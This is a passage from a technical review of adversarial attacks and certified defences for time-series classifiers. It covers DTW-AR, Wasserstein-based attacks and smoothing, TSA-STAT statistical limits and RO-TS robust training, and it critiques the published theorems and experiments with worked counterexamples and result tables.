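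Taken literally, the rule for choosing the output does not require the returned window to fool the classifier. It also picks the window with the lowest difference between two distances, and that difference can be low because the Euclidean distance is large.

The algorithm has no hard bound either. The problem statement includes a DTW limit $\delta$, but the steps never use it. Unlike PGD, DTW-AR never checks how far the perturbed window is from the original.

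### Path cost as a bound on DTW

The theory behind the random path starts from the definition of DTW as the lowest cost over all paths, so no single path can cost less:

$$\mathrm{DTW}(X, X') \le C_P(X, X').$$

If the path cost is at most $\delta$, so is the DTW distance, provided both use the same mismatch measure. This applies to the path cost, not to the combined loss $L_{\text{DTW}}$.

Belkhouja and colleagues go further in their second theorem, claiming that once the attack has minimised the cost along the random path $P$, $P$ is the optimal path and its cost equals the DTW distance. Minimising the cost along a random path would then be equivalent to minimising DTW.

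The claim fails for the series $X = (5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. Let the path match the first three readings of $X$ to the first reading of $X'$ and then proceed diagonally:

$$(1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (4,2), (5,3), \dots, (10,8), (10,9), (10,10).$$

With absolute mismatches, a first reading of $x$ adds $|5 - x| + |5 - x| + |0 - x|$ to the total. This sum has a minimum of 5, at $x = 5$. Every other reading of $X'$ matches only zeros, so it should be 0. The minimiser is therefore $X' = (5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, and its mismatches along the path total 5. Its DTW distance from $X$ is 0, because a better path matches both fives in $X$ to the single five in $X'$ and all the zeros to zeros.

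The theorem still fails with squared mismatches. The best first reading is then $10/3$, which gives a path cost of 16.7 and a DTW distance of 5.6. Adding the misclassification loss doesn't fix the theorem either, since a classifier may already assign the minimiser to the target class with a lead of 5.

The published proof assumes that a sum of mismatches can be minimised by minimising each one separately. This is impossible when one new reading is matched to several different original readings. The first reading above, for example, cannot equal both 5 and 0. The problem is common, because every path other than the diagonal matches at least one reading of $X'$ to two or more readings of $X$. The cost of such a path can reach zero only if those original readings are equal.

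Belkhouja and colleagues also support the theorem with an experiment on ECG200, a set of heartbeat recordings. To compare two paths, they define PathSim, which sums the distance from each cell in each path to the nearest cell in the other path, then divides by $2T$. During the attack, the PathSim between the random path and the current optimal path fell towards zero.

Two paths can have a low PathSim and still have different costs. In the ten-reading example, one of the optimal paths differs from the random path in a single cell, using $(3,2)$ instead of $(3,1)$. Their PathSim is only 0.1, but because of that cell the random path has a cost of 5 and the optimal path a cost of 0. In a window of 128 readings, the same difference would give a PathSim below 0.01.

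The error makes DTW-AR's search narrower than the theorem implies, but the inequality is still a safe bound. Path cost is never less than the DTW distance, so an attacker who limited path cost to $\delta$ would stay within the DTW limit but might miss some windows that also meet it.

### Readings that can drift

The reward for Euclidean distance causes a more serious problem. When the reward and the penalty have equal weights, moving a reading that matches only one original reading away adds about as much to the reward as to the penalty.

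For $X = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$, the path $(1,1), (2,1), (3,2), (4,3), (5,4), (5,5)$ moves the peak one step earlier. The table shows what each reading $x$ of $X'$ adds to $L_{\text{DTW}}$ when mismatches are absolute and both weights are 0.5.

| Reading of $X'$ | Original readings it matches | Contribution to the loss | Values of $x$ with the lowest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | $0.5\lvert x\rvert$ | 0 |
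| 2 | 1 | $0.5(\lvert x-1\rvert - \lvert x\rvert)$ | 1 or more |
| 3 | 0 | $0.5(\lvert x\rvert - \lvert x-1\rvert)$ | 0 or less |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Any value |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Any value |

The series $(0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, 0, 10)$ both have the lowest possible $L_{\text{DTW}}$, which is $-1$. The first has a DTW distance of 0 from $X$, but the second has a distance of 10, because every path must match its last reading to the last reading of $X$. Since the loss is the same for both, the attack can raise the last reading without a penalty if that helps to fool the classifier.

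With squared mismatches, the attack can lower $L_{\text{DTW}}$ by moving readings away. The second reading contributes $0.5\big((x-1)^2 - x^2\big) = 0.5 - x$, which falls without limit as $x$ grows. With a step size of 0.01, each step raises the reading by 0.01, so it could reach 50 after 5,000 steps if the misclassification loss didn't counteract the increase. The output rule would then favour the most extreme version, since it has the lowest $L_{\text{DTW}}$.

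Many readings can be affected. If the path has $h$ moves that advance only the original series, at least $T - h$ readings of $X'$ each match only one original reading. For a window of 128 readings and 30 such moves, that is at least 98.

Setting $\alpha_1$ above $\alpha_2$ would make the penalty outgrow the reward for every reading. Even then, the tester needs to compute the exact DTW distance of each finished example and discard those above $\delta$. This requires computing one full grid per example, which takes little computation compared with 5,000 gradient steps. Belkhouja and colleagues plot the path cost for some examples over the first 100 steps but do not report the final DTW distances from the original windows.

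### Success rates

The main experiments use five multichannel datasets: AtrialFibrillation (heart rhythm), Heartbeat (heart sounds), ERing (hand gestures), Epilepsy and RacketSports. The attacked network has one convolutional layer with 66 filters of length 12, max pooling of length 12, and a dense layer. Belkhouja and colleagues measure the share of altered windows that a network assigns to the target class.

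In the white-box setting, the attack succeeded for every window and every target class on all five datasets. Its success rate is higher than that of the attack by Karim and colleagues, which found no adversarial example for many inputs. But complete success is weak evidence of a good attack when the size of the change is unlimited, because replacing a walking window with a real recording of jogging would also make an accurate classifier label it "jogging".

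For the black-box results, Belkhouja and colleagues made the altered windows on the convolutional network and transferred them to other networks without any queries. One target had two convolutional layers, and others used an LSTM (a recurrent network) or a Transformer. The table gives the LSTM and Transformer results in percent. "Fooled" is the share of altered windows assigned to the target class, and "after PGD" is the same share for a network trained on PGD examples.

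| Dataset | LSTM: clean accuracy | LSTM: fooled | LSTM: fooled after PGD | Transformer: clean accuracy | Transformer: fooled | Transformer: fooled after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 26 | 97 | 93 | 22 | 95 | 95 |
| Epilepsy | 61 | 89 | 75 | 61 | 85 | 65 |
| ERing | 74 | 98 | 91 | 38 | 73 | 69 |
| Heartbeat | 73 | 65 | 55 | 71 | 91 | 85 |
| RacketSports | 86 | 91 | 85 | 66 | 73 | 66 |

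Several of these networks were poor classifiers before the attack. AtrialFibrillation has three classes, so guessing would be right about a third of the time, yet the LSTM was right on 26% of clean windows and the Transformer on 22%. The convolutional network reached only 40%. If the Transformer's errors were spread evenly over the two wrong classes, about 39% of unaltered windows would already be assigned to a randomly chosen wrong target class. Belkhouja and colleagues write that attacks on poor classifiers don't give trustworthy results and that they therefore used datasets on which the classifier beats guessing, but the LSTM and Transformer did not beat guessing on AtrialFibrillation.

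The RacketSports result for the LSTM is more convincing. The LSTM classified 86% of clean windows correctly and assigned 91% of altered windows to the target class. The rate may be this high on a different kind of network because the networks share a weakness, or the attack may have changed the signal so much that it really contains features of the target class. Final distances and a check by people would help to distinguish these explanations.

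The attack was less successful on some of the other multivariate datasets in the archive, where no more than half of the altered windows were classified as the target class. Belkhouja and colleagues say that the noise attacks did no better on those datasets.

### Comparisons with other attacks

The noise attacks had a disadvantage in these comparisons. Belkhouja and colleagues limited FGSM and PGD to an $\varepsilon$ below 1, less than half of what these attacks needed on most WISDM windows, but did not limit DTW-AR.

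The Carlini and Wagner attack has no fixed noise limit, but its success on other networks depends on its confidence setting. Belkhouja and colleagues report that this setting matters for DTW-AR on ECG200, but they don't give the value they used for the Carlini and Wagner attack. They also describe FGSM and PGD as untargeted, so it is unclear how they scored these attacks on a measure that counts only the target class.

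Removing the Euclidean reward by setting $\alpha_2$ to 0 made DTW-AR less effective against networks trained on noise. Belkhouja and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward helps the attack find examples that noise attacks cannot. The reward may also help simply by producing larger changes. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing attacks with and without the reward at equal final distances.

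One of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much the timing change contributes. They trained networks on windows warped by deleting random readings and resampling the rest to the original length. On Epilepsy, the network classified 90% of newly warped windows correctly but only 26% of DTW-AR examples. On RacketSports, the figures were 83% and 52%. The comparison is imperfect because the networks had been trained on this kind of warping, but it suggests that much of the damage comes from the optimised values.

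Belkhouja and colleagues also aligned each channel separately instead of using one alignment for all channels, which made no major difference to the attack. This is plausible, since the attack can already change each channel's values independently under a common alignment.

### Variety and speed

Drawing several paths for the same window produces several adversarial examples. Belkhouja and colleagues counted an example as distinct if its distance from every other example was above a threshold. Depending on the dataset, 87% to 93% of examples were distinct with an $\ell_2$ threshold of 0.1, and 96% to 98% were distinct with a DTW threshold of 0.1.

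These thresholds are very low. A RacketSports window has 30 steps and six channels, so an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.1 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.0075 per reading. For Heartbeat it is about 0.0006. The test shows that the examples are not numerical copies, but two examples could pass it and still look identical.

The figures also imply that the experiment's DTW distance summed unsquared mismatches, unless DTW and $\ell_2$ were scaled differently. If DTW summed squared mismatches, any two examples within 0.1 in $\ell_2$ would be within 0.01 under DTW, so at most 87% of the AtrialFibrillation examples could be distinct at a DTW threshold of 0.01. The reported figure is 100%. The containment theorem does not hold for DTW with unsquared mismatches.

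The results support part of the original claim about speed. Each step of DTW-AR was orders of magnitude faster than a step that computed DTW, even when that step used one of two accelerated methods. But this comparison leaves out soft-DTW, the direct alternative for an attacker. Belkhouja and colleagues also found that the Carlini and Wagner attack was faster than DTW-AR. Average times for one targeted example ranged from 1.18 to 28.3 minutes across both attacks and all five datasets, and DTW-AR was slower on large windows such as those in Heartbeat.

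### Later use and other approaches

No one appears to have independently replicated the classifier experiments. CySER's *Security of Time Series Machine Learning* (2025), a set of workshop slides from the university where the attack originated, still describes the method as accounting for shifts, scaling and changes of frequency. The DTW distance fits that description, except for amplitude scaling, but the attack optimises none of these changes.

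Later attacks have mostly tried to make altered signals harder to notice in other ways. Gu, Zhong and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, restrict their noise to high frequencies because they consider slow changes, such as square waves, easier to see. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) adds a discriminator, a second network meant to distinguish altered series from originals, and trains the attack to evade it. Neither approach builds on random alignment paths.

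The closest thing to independent reuse is a test on anomaly detectors, which flag unusual windows instead of assigning them to activities. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) attacked COUTA, a neural network that scores how anomalous each window is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. They used a DTW-based attack that they credit to Belkhouja's group, with a DTW budget of 1.0. The F1-score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, and the ROC AUC measures how well the scores rank anomalies above normal windows.

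| Dataset | F1 before attack | F1 under attack | ROC AUC before attack | ROC AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.938 | 0.698 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.987 | 0.846 |

The attack nearly eliminated useful alarms on UCR-1, but the detector still ranked windows fairly well. Part of the fall in F1 may therefore come from scores crossing a fixed threshold.

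The stated budget makes these results more informative than those from an attack without a limit, but they don't separate the effect of changed timing from that of changed values. Liu and colleagues calculate DTW distance as the square root of the summed squared mismatches, so a DTW budget of 1.0 includes all noise with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.0. In a single-channel window of 50 readings, that allows a change of 0.14 at every reading without any warping.

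## Other limits on change: transport cost and summary statistics

Researchers have proposed two other ways to limit how much a time series may change, each with its own attack and guarantee. The first limits transport cost, a measure of how much the signal is moved along the time axis. The second requires summary statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation, to stay nearly the same.

### Moving mass through time

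The Wasserstein distance treats each reading as a pile of earth at its time step. Turning one series into another means moving earth between steps, and the distance is the lowest total cost, where each unit of earth costs 1 per step moved. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, calculate it for a single channel from running totals:

$$W(X, X') = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big|\sum_{j=1}^{i} X(j) - \sum_{j=1}^{i} X'(j)\Big|.$$

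The difference between the running totals at step $i$ is the amount of earth that has to cross from step $i$ to step $i+1$, so there is no need to search for the best transport plan.

If the peak in $(0,0,1,0,0,0,0)$ moves two steps later, the running totals change from $(0,0,1,1,1,1,1)$ to $(0,0,0,0,1,1,1)$. They differ by 1 at two steps, so the cost is 2. The table compares three measures for a pulse of height 1 that stays away from the edges of the window.

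| Measure | Moved 1 step | Moved 5 steps | Moved 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared $\ell_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DTW | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transport cost | 1 | 5 | 20 |

Only transport cost distinguishes a short move from a long one, which is an advantage when a small delay is harmless but a large one changes the label.

### Negative readings and unequal totals

The limit on transport cost came from attacks on images, where pixel intensities are never negative. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, divide each image by its total intensity so that the two images being compared have the same total. Accelerometer readings can be negative, and a channel's total changes with the sensor's orientation and the window's starting point. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they handle either problem.

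If the totals differ, the formula still gives a number, but that number depends on where the difference occurs. Adding 0.1 to the last of 128 readings gives 0.1, while adding it to the first gives 12.8, because the running totals then differ at every step. A constant offset of 0.01, such as a slight calibration error, gives 82.6.

Dividing by the total doesn't solve this. A series normalised to a mean of zero has a total of zero, so the division is undefined. For other series, the division makes a movement identical to a half-strength copy of it. Subtracting each window's mean makes the totals equal, but the attacker can then add adjacent positive and negative changes where there was no mass to move, at a small transport cost.

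The formula therefore gives rapid noise a lower cost than slow noise. If 128 added values alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, the cost is 6.4. If the same values are arranged as 64 positives followed by 64 negatives, the cost is 409.6, although the $\ell_2$ norm is the same.

For the 2 Hz sine movement, shifting the window 60 milliseconds later has a transport cost of about 244, while adding a 10 Hz tremor as strong as the movement has a transport cost of only 88. A transport bound that allows the shift therefore also allows a tremor 2.8 times as strong as the movement. The $\ell_2$ bound that allows the same shift limits the tremor to about three quarters of the movement's strength.

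### The Wasserstein attack

Wang and colleagues add a second projection to PGD. Each ordinary PGD step clips the series to an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The program then checks the transport cost and, if it is above a separate limit, reduces it by gradient descent until it is within that limit or the program runs out of steps.

This second projection finds a series inside the limit but not necessarily the closest one. Clipping first gives it a better starting point, and the attack generally succeeded more often with clipping.

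The main experiments use three ECG datasets from the UCR archive and four types of network. An attack succeeds if the network assigns any wrong label. The highest success rates were 100% on ECG5000 (which has five classes), 74% on ECGFiveDays and 62% on ECG200. Wang and colleagues attribute the ECG5000 result partly to overlapping classes. This overlap also makes it more likely that an altered heartbeat truly belongs to another class, and they did not check whether the original labels still applied.

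Loosening one of the limits sometimes lowered the attack's success rate. A looser limit allows every change that a tighter one does, so a perfect search would never do worse. The drop indicates that the search missed some adversarial examples, and the classifiers may be more vulnerable than the reported rates suggest.

The comparison with ordinary PGD has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues set PGD's $\ell_\infty$ limit to the largest change at any reading in their Wasserstein examples, and their attack then usually had the higher success rate. But all of those examples lie within PGD's limit, so PGD could have found them too. Its lower success rate must come from a weaker search and is not evidence that transport cost is the better distance.

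The clipping also removes much of the attack's freedom to change timing. The defence experiments used an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1 or 0.2, and a limit of 0.1 allows almost no shift of the 2 Hz sine. The attack is closer to a noise attack with an extra restriction than to one that moves events.

The scale of the transport limits is unclear too. Wang and colleagues give an example with a transport distance of 0.01 and a largest change of 0.2 at a single reading. Their formula cannot produce this pair, because the distance is never smaller than the largest change at a single reading. They may have rescaled the distance without saying so.

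### Wasserstein smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. If one class leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that sufficiently small changes to the input cannot alter the predicted class.

Levine and Feizi designed a version for transport cost. Instead of adding noise to each reading separately, it adds a random flow $\delta_i$ between each pair of neighbours:

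$$X'(i) = X(i) + \delta_{i-1} - \delta_i.$$

Whatever leaves one step arrives at the next, so the series total stays the same. Over a stretch of $k$ steps in the middle of the series, the flows inside the stretch cancel and only the two at its ends affect the sum. The variance of that sum is $2\sigma^2$, compared with $k\sigma^2$ for independent noise, so the classifier can still use the amount of signal in each region.

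If the winning class has an average score of $p$ over the noisy copies, the guarantee covers every change with a transport cost of up to

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $p = 0.99$, $\rho$ is 0.016. On handwritten digits with the same $\sigma$, Levine and Feizi kept 97.98% accuracy and certified a median radius of 0.0132. These radii are distances between images whose total intensity is 1, so they cannot be compared directly with the costs for the sine.

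Wang and colleagues applied this defence to ECGs, using 100 noisy copies per series. A score estimated from so few copies is uncertain. Even if all 100 agree, the 95% lower confidence limit for $p$ is 0.97, which certifies a radius of only 0.012 at $\sigma = 0.01$. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies to estimate the score.

Wang and colleagues raised $\sigma$ to 0.1 and measured how much accuracy smoothing recovered on examples that had already fooled the undefended network, so accuracy started at zero. Smoothing recovered some accuracy at small transport distances, but the gain was limited beyond 0.06, the largest radius they could certify. When the attack used an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.2, the gain was very small at every distance.

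Even these modest gains may overstate the protection, because an adaptive attack would target the smoothed classifier, as Levine and Feizi did in their tests. The guarantee also covers only altered series with the same total as the original. The published attack does not require the total to stay the same, so some of its examples may fall outside the guarantee no matter how small the change is.

### Limits on summary statistics

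Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, drop the comparison of individual readings altogether. In their framework, TSA-STAT, an altered window counts as close to the original if

$$\|S_i(X') - S_i(X)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Each $S_i$ is a statistic with one value per channel, and the norm is its largest change in any channel. They considered nine statistics and chose the mean, standard deviation, root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how much extreme values dominate). The root mean square is redundant because its square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation.

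The attack searches over polynomial transformations of the signal:

$$X' = \sum_{k=0}^{d} a_k X^k.$$

The powers apply to each reading separately, and every reading has its own coefficients. Belkhouja and Doppa used degrees 1 and 2, because higher degrees brought little improvement. Gradient descent adjusts the coefficients to lower the Carlini and Wagner loss for a chosen wrong class plus a second loss that adds up the changes in the statistics. As in DTW-AR, the attack penalises change but does not enforce the limits $\varepsilon_i$.

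Added noise can reproduce any change a polynomial makes to a single window, so their claim to prove that polynomials reach more adversarial examples is false in that case. The claim makes sense for a universal attack, which applies the same coefficients to many windows. Fixed noise changes every window by the same amount, whereas a polynomial changes each window according to its own readings.

Two of the nine test datasets, WISDM and HAPT, are from activity recognition. HAPT has 12 classes of activities and postural transitions. On both, at least 70% of the altered windows received the target label in most settings, including on networks trained on noise attacks. The attacks transferred less well to recurrent networks, succeeding 41% to 50% of the time on WISDM and 37% to 43% on HAPT. Training on TSA-STAT examples did not reduce accuracy on unaltered data and sometimes raised it, for example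 from 90% to 97% for one network on the SC dataset.

### What the certificate covers

Belkhouja and Doppa also offer a guarantee. Their program classifies many copies of a window with random noise added, and does the same with noise that has an average offset $\mu$ on each channel. From the shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the two most common labels, it computes a bound $\delta$ on the largest offset:

$$\delta^2 = \max_{\alpha}\frac{2}{\alpha\, s}\,A(\alpha), \qquad A(\alpha) = -\ln\!\Big(1 - p_1 - p_2 + 2\big(\tfrac12(p_1^{1-\alpha} + p_2^{1-\alpha})\big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\Big),$$

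where $s$ is the sum of all entries in the noise's covariance matrix.

The TSA-STAT proof measures the offset with the covariance matrix of the noise, but it should use the inverse of that matrix. Two noise distributions with different averages overlap more when the noise is stronger, so the same vote should certify a larger offset. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018), on which the proof builds, multiplies by the variance, and *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) likewise uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. For one channel with a noise variance of 0.1, the published $\delta$ is ten times too large. If the program draws new noise at each of 200 time steps, the correct bound is smaller by a further factor of about 14.

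With the formula corrected, the certificate covers only one change, adding a constant of up to $\delta$ to all readings of each channel. If a classifier decides by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, this change will not alter the vote.

Belkhouja and Doppa make the much stronger claim that the original classifier gives the same label to every window whose channel means are within $\delta$ of the original window's. This cannot hold for a useful classifier. Replacing every reading with its channel's mean leaves the means unchanged, so the classifier would have to give the same label to a person walking and a motionless phone with the same average readings.

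They also say that bounds for the other statistics follow from the bound on the mean. But adding a constant to a channel does not change its standard deviation, skewness or kurtosis, so a guarantee against constant offsets does not cover changes in these statistics. For WISDM, they report a certified bound of at least 1 for about 28% of the test windows. This figure depends on the inverted formula, so it does not show that the network can tolerate such offsets.

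### Statistics that ignore order

None of the chosen statistics depends on the order of the readings. The series $(0.2,\ 0.9,\ 0.4,\ -0.1)$ and $(-0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.9)$ both have a mean of 0.35 and the same standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis. Sorting a whole window of walking data in this way turns its steps into a single slow ramp. Autocorrelation, which compares readings at different times, would detect the change. It was among the nine original candidates but is not in the final sets.

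Reversing a window only reorders its samples, so the summary statistics stay the same, but the true label can change. When a person lies down from standing, the gravity signal moves from one sensor axis to another, and the reversed recording resembles a person getting up. HAPT treats these two transitions as separate classes.

This limit is therefore too permissive for changes of timing, since shifts and stretches easily satisfy it. Moving the 2 Hz sine by 60 milliseconds changes its mean and standard deviation by less than 0.02 each. Doubling its frequency also leaves them nearly unchanged, although doubling the frequency of a walking signal would make the walk impossibly fast.

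The slides *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning* call TSA-STAT "too complex" for one kind of perturbation and then introduce DTW to account for shifts, scaling and changes of frequency. They illustrate this with two motion-capture recordings of the same walking sequence. Belkhouja and colleagues also say that a signal whose frequency has changed through the Doppler effect stays close to the original under DTW but not under Euclidean distance. DTW matches such signals more directly than a set of averages does and, unlike the averages, takes the order of events into account.

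For wearables, the same slides describe StatOpt, a version of TSA-STAT that generates training examples resembling natural sensor disturbances, such as rotations, changes of amplitude and hardware faults. StatOpt preserves skewness, kurtosis and body acceleration. Body acceleration is the combined acceleration across all axes, which generally stays the same when the sensor rotates. StatOpt is a more natural use of order-blind statistics because none of these disturbances mainly affects timing.

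### Shaping the noise instead

SFAttack, by Gu and colleagues, adds high-frequency noise within an $\ell_2$ limit and does not move events in time. The noise falls mostly on a shapelet half as long as the series, and the rest of the series gets a tenth of the weight. The attack keeps the noise at high frequencies by removing the lowest quarter of its frequency components.

SFAttack succeeded on about 83% of series on average across three datasets and three classifiers, compared with 81% for PGD, and its noise was smaller in $\ell_2$. The shapelet contributed little to the success rate. In a test on ECGs, replacing it with a random segment of the same length lowered success only from 82.6% to 81.9%, though the noise grew by 15%. The reported $\ell_2$ sizes, from 4.6 to 15.3, are hard to reconcile with the stated budget of 0.25.

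Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, found further evidence for using high-frequency noise in tests on 128 UCR datasets. Shifting the noise towards high frequencies barely changed the success rate against InceptionTime (73.8% instead of 73.6%) but reduced the average $\ell_2$ distance from 1.06 to 0.74. Such noise would also have a low transport cost, since rapid changes cancel in the running totals.

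### What each measure forgives

The table assumes the published transport formula without normalisation, and the statistics that TSA-STAT uses.

| Change | $\ell_2$ norm | DTW | Transport cost | Summary statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Only very small shifts, or whole cycles of a repetitive signal | Yes, except for mismatches at the ends | Short shifts, with a cost that grows with distance | Yes, if the new readings resemble those they replace |
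| Stretch | Only very small stretches | Yes, except for mismatches at the ends | Small stretches, with a cost that grows with displacement | Yes, if the mix of values stays similar |
| Amplitude scaling | Only small changes | Only small changes | Only small changes, though dividing by the total would forgive all scaling | Only small changes, because the standard deviation changes |
| Single spike | Yes, if its squared height fits the squared bound | Yes, if its squared mismatch fits the bound | Cheap near the end of the window and expensive near the start | Small spikes only, because tall ones change skewness and kurtosis |
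| Reordering | Only if the exchanged readings are similar | Generally not, although repeated values can hide some changes | Cheap between neighbouring steps | Yes, in any order |

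## Training classifiers to withstand temporal distortion

Researchers have tried four ways to make classifiers tolerate changes in timing: training on randomly warped windows, training on DTW-AR examples, searching for harmful changes during training, and redesigning the network.

| Defence | What it promises | Published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training on random warps | Good average accuracy on similar warps | Random warps and DTW-AR examples |
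| Training on DTW-AR examples | Resistance to that attack | DTW-AR examples, noise attacks and random warps |
| RO-TS, which searches for harmful changes during training | Low loss under the worst change near each training series | Noise attacks and Gaussian noise |
| Changes to the network's design | The same label after a shift or warp | Fixed shifts, or accuracy on unaltered data |

### Random warps and DTW-AR examples

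Belkhouja and colleagues compared the two kinds of training data on a convolutional network. They made their random warps by deleting readings and resampling the rest. These warps are small and local, with no shift or uniform stretch of the whole window, because the deletions are spread across the window and the resampling largely cancels them. The smoothing filter that follows is only one reading wide, so it changes nothing. If the code deletes 12 of 128 readings, a reading in the middle typically moves by about two steps, or 40 milliseconds at 50 Hz.

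The table gives accuracy in percent. The column for standard training comes from a separate experiment on unaltered windows.

| Dataset | Standard training: clean | Random-warp training: clean | Random-warp training: warps | Random-warp training: DTW-AR | DTW-AR training: clean | DTW-AR training: warps | DTW-AR training: DTW-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 40 | 42 | 42 | 29 | 42 | 38 | 82 |
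| Epilepsy | 95 | 90 | 90 | 26 | 98 | 93 | 96 |
| ERing | 94 | 90 | 89 | 43 | 96 | 90 | 99 |
| Heartbeat | 70 | 70 | 68 | 20 | 75 | 72 | 96 |
| RacketSports | 86 | 86 | 83 | 52 | 86 | 80 | 92 |

DTW-AR training raised accuracy on the Epilepsy dataset's DTW-AR examples from 26% to 96%, and it did not reduce clean accuracy on any of the five datasets.

The random warps are the only changes in this table that alter timing alone, and DTW-AR training looks less impressive against them. Networks trained with DTW-AR lost 3 to 6 points relative to their own clean accuracy, while networks trained on random warps lost at most 3. Belkhouja and colleagues did not report how a network with standard training handles the same warps, so it is unclear whether either kind of training improved tolerance to timing changes.

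The mixture of DTW-AR examples used in training also affects robustness. Networks trained only on examples made without the Euclidean reward resisted noise attacks about as well as the others but failed against some DTW-AR attacks. Training only on examples made with the reward gave the worst results.

### Old attacks and new ones

On four of the five datasets, the DTW-AR-trained network was more accurate on attacked windows than on clean ones (82% versus 42% on AtrialFibrillation). Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the window unchanged. The attacked windows were therefore not the worst cases for the trained network.

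In their main tests of DTW-AR training, Belkhouja and colleagues used examples that had already fooled a network without adversarial training. They do not say which network they used to make the examples in the table. For either set of examples, they do not report generating new attacks against the trained network, as an adaptive attack requires.

This can overstate robustness. Suppose, for example, that an attacker can shift a walking window by up to two steps. The table gives the score for "walking" minus the highest score among the other classes, so a negative number means the window is misclassified.

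| Shift in steps | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| After adversarial training | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The attacker finds that the network misclassifies the window when it is shifted by +2, and the defender trains on that example. A static test replays the +2 shift, which the network now classifies correctly, so accuracy on this window rises from 0% to 100%. An adaptive attacker searches all five shifts again and finds a new error at −2, so robust accuracy on the window is still 0% after training.

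Static testing doesn't explain why attacked windows were easier to classify than clean ones. The attack may leave traces that reveal the correct class. With two classes, DTW-AR always pushes a window towards the wrong one, so a network that learns to recognise the push can choose the other. Belkhouja and colleagues mention a similar risk of leaking labels as a reason for keeping their FGSM and PGD noise small.

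Rerunning DTW-AR against the trained network would not be enough to show whether training had helped, because without a distance limit the attack would probably succeed either way. A fair comparison would set one DTW bound and run new attacks on both networks within it.

### RO-TS and the global alignment kernel

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, build the search for harmful changes into training itself. Their method, RO-TS (Robust Training for Time-Series), starts from the two-level problem that Mądry and colleagues used for images, with a time-series distance $d$ as the limit:

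$$\min_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{a_i} L(w, X_i + a_i, y_i) \quad \text{such that} \quad d(X_i, X_i + a_i) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights and $a_i$ for the change to training series $i$. RO-TS replaces the hard limit with a penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$\min_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{a_i} \big[L(w, X_i + a_i, y_i) - \lambda\, d(X_i, X_i + a_i)\big].$$

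Belkhouja and colleagues call the two problems equivalent, but a single $\lambda$ does not correspond to a known $\varepsilon$. A distortion can grow whenever the extra loss outweighs the penalty, so the trained network has no stated budget within which it should be robust.

For the distance, they use the global alignment kernel (GAK), which adds up a score for every alignment path $P$ in the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all paths:

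$$k(X, X') = \sum_{P \in \mathcal{A}} e^{-C_P(X, X')/\nu}, \qquad d_{\text{GAK}} = -\nu \log k.$$

$C_P$ is the mismatch along the path. This is the same soft minimum as in soft-DTW, with $\nu$ in place of $\gamma$. The best path alone contributes $e^{-\mathrm{DTW}/\nu}$, and no path contributes more, so the sum lies between that value and $|\mathcal{A}|$ times that value. Taking logarithms gives

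$$\mathrm{DTW} - \nu \log|\mathcal{A}| \;\le\; d_{\text{GAK}} \;\le\; \mathrm{DTW}.$$

The two distances therefore agree as $\nu$ approaches zero, but in practice $\nu$ was not small. One of the two recipes in the appendix sets it to the median distance between training series. For series of length 61, $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ is about 103, so with this recipe the bound allows the two distances to differ by about 103 times that median.

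With a large $\nu$, the GAK distance from a series to itself can also be larger than its distance to a different series. For example, take $X = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$ with absolute mismatches and $\nu = 2$, which is the step-by-step distance between $X$ and a copy with its peak one step later. The GAK distance from $X$ to itself is −9.6, but from $X$ to a flat line of zeros it is −10.1. This happens because the kernel counts all 321 paths between $X$ and itself, and most of them match the peak to zeros. In a case like this, an attacker can lower the penalty by erasing the peak, which is not a change of timing and could well change the true label.

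### The moving average

To adjust $a_i$, the program needs the gradient of $\log k$, which is $\nabla k / k$. Computing it exactly requires a full grid of cells for every series at every step, so RO-TS samples some paths instead.

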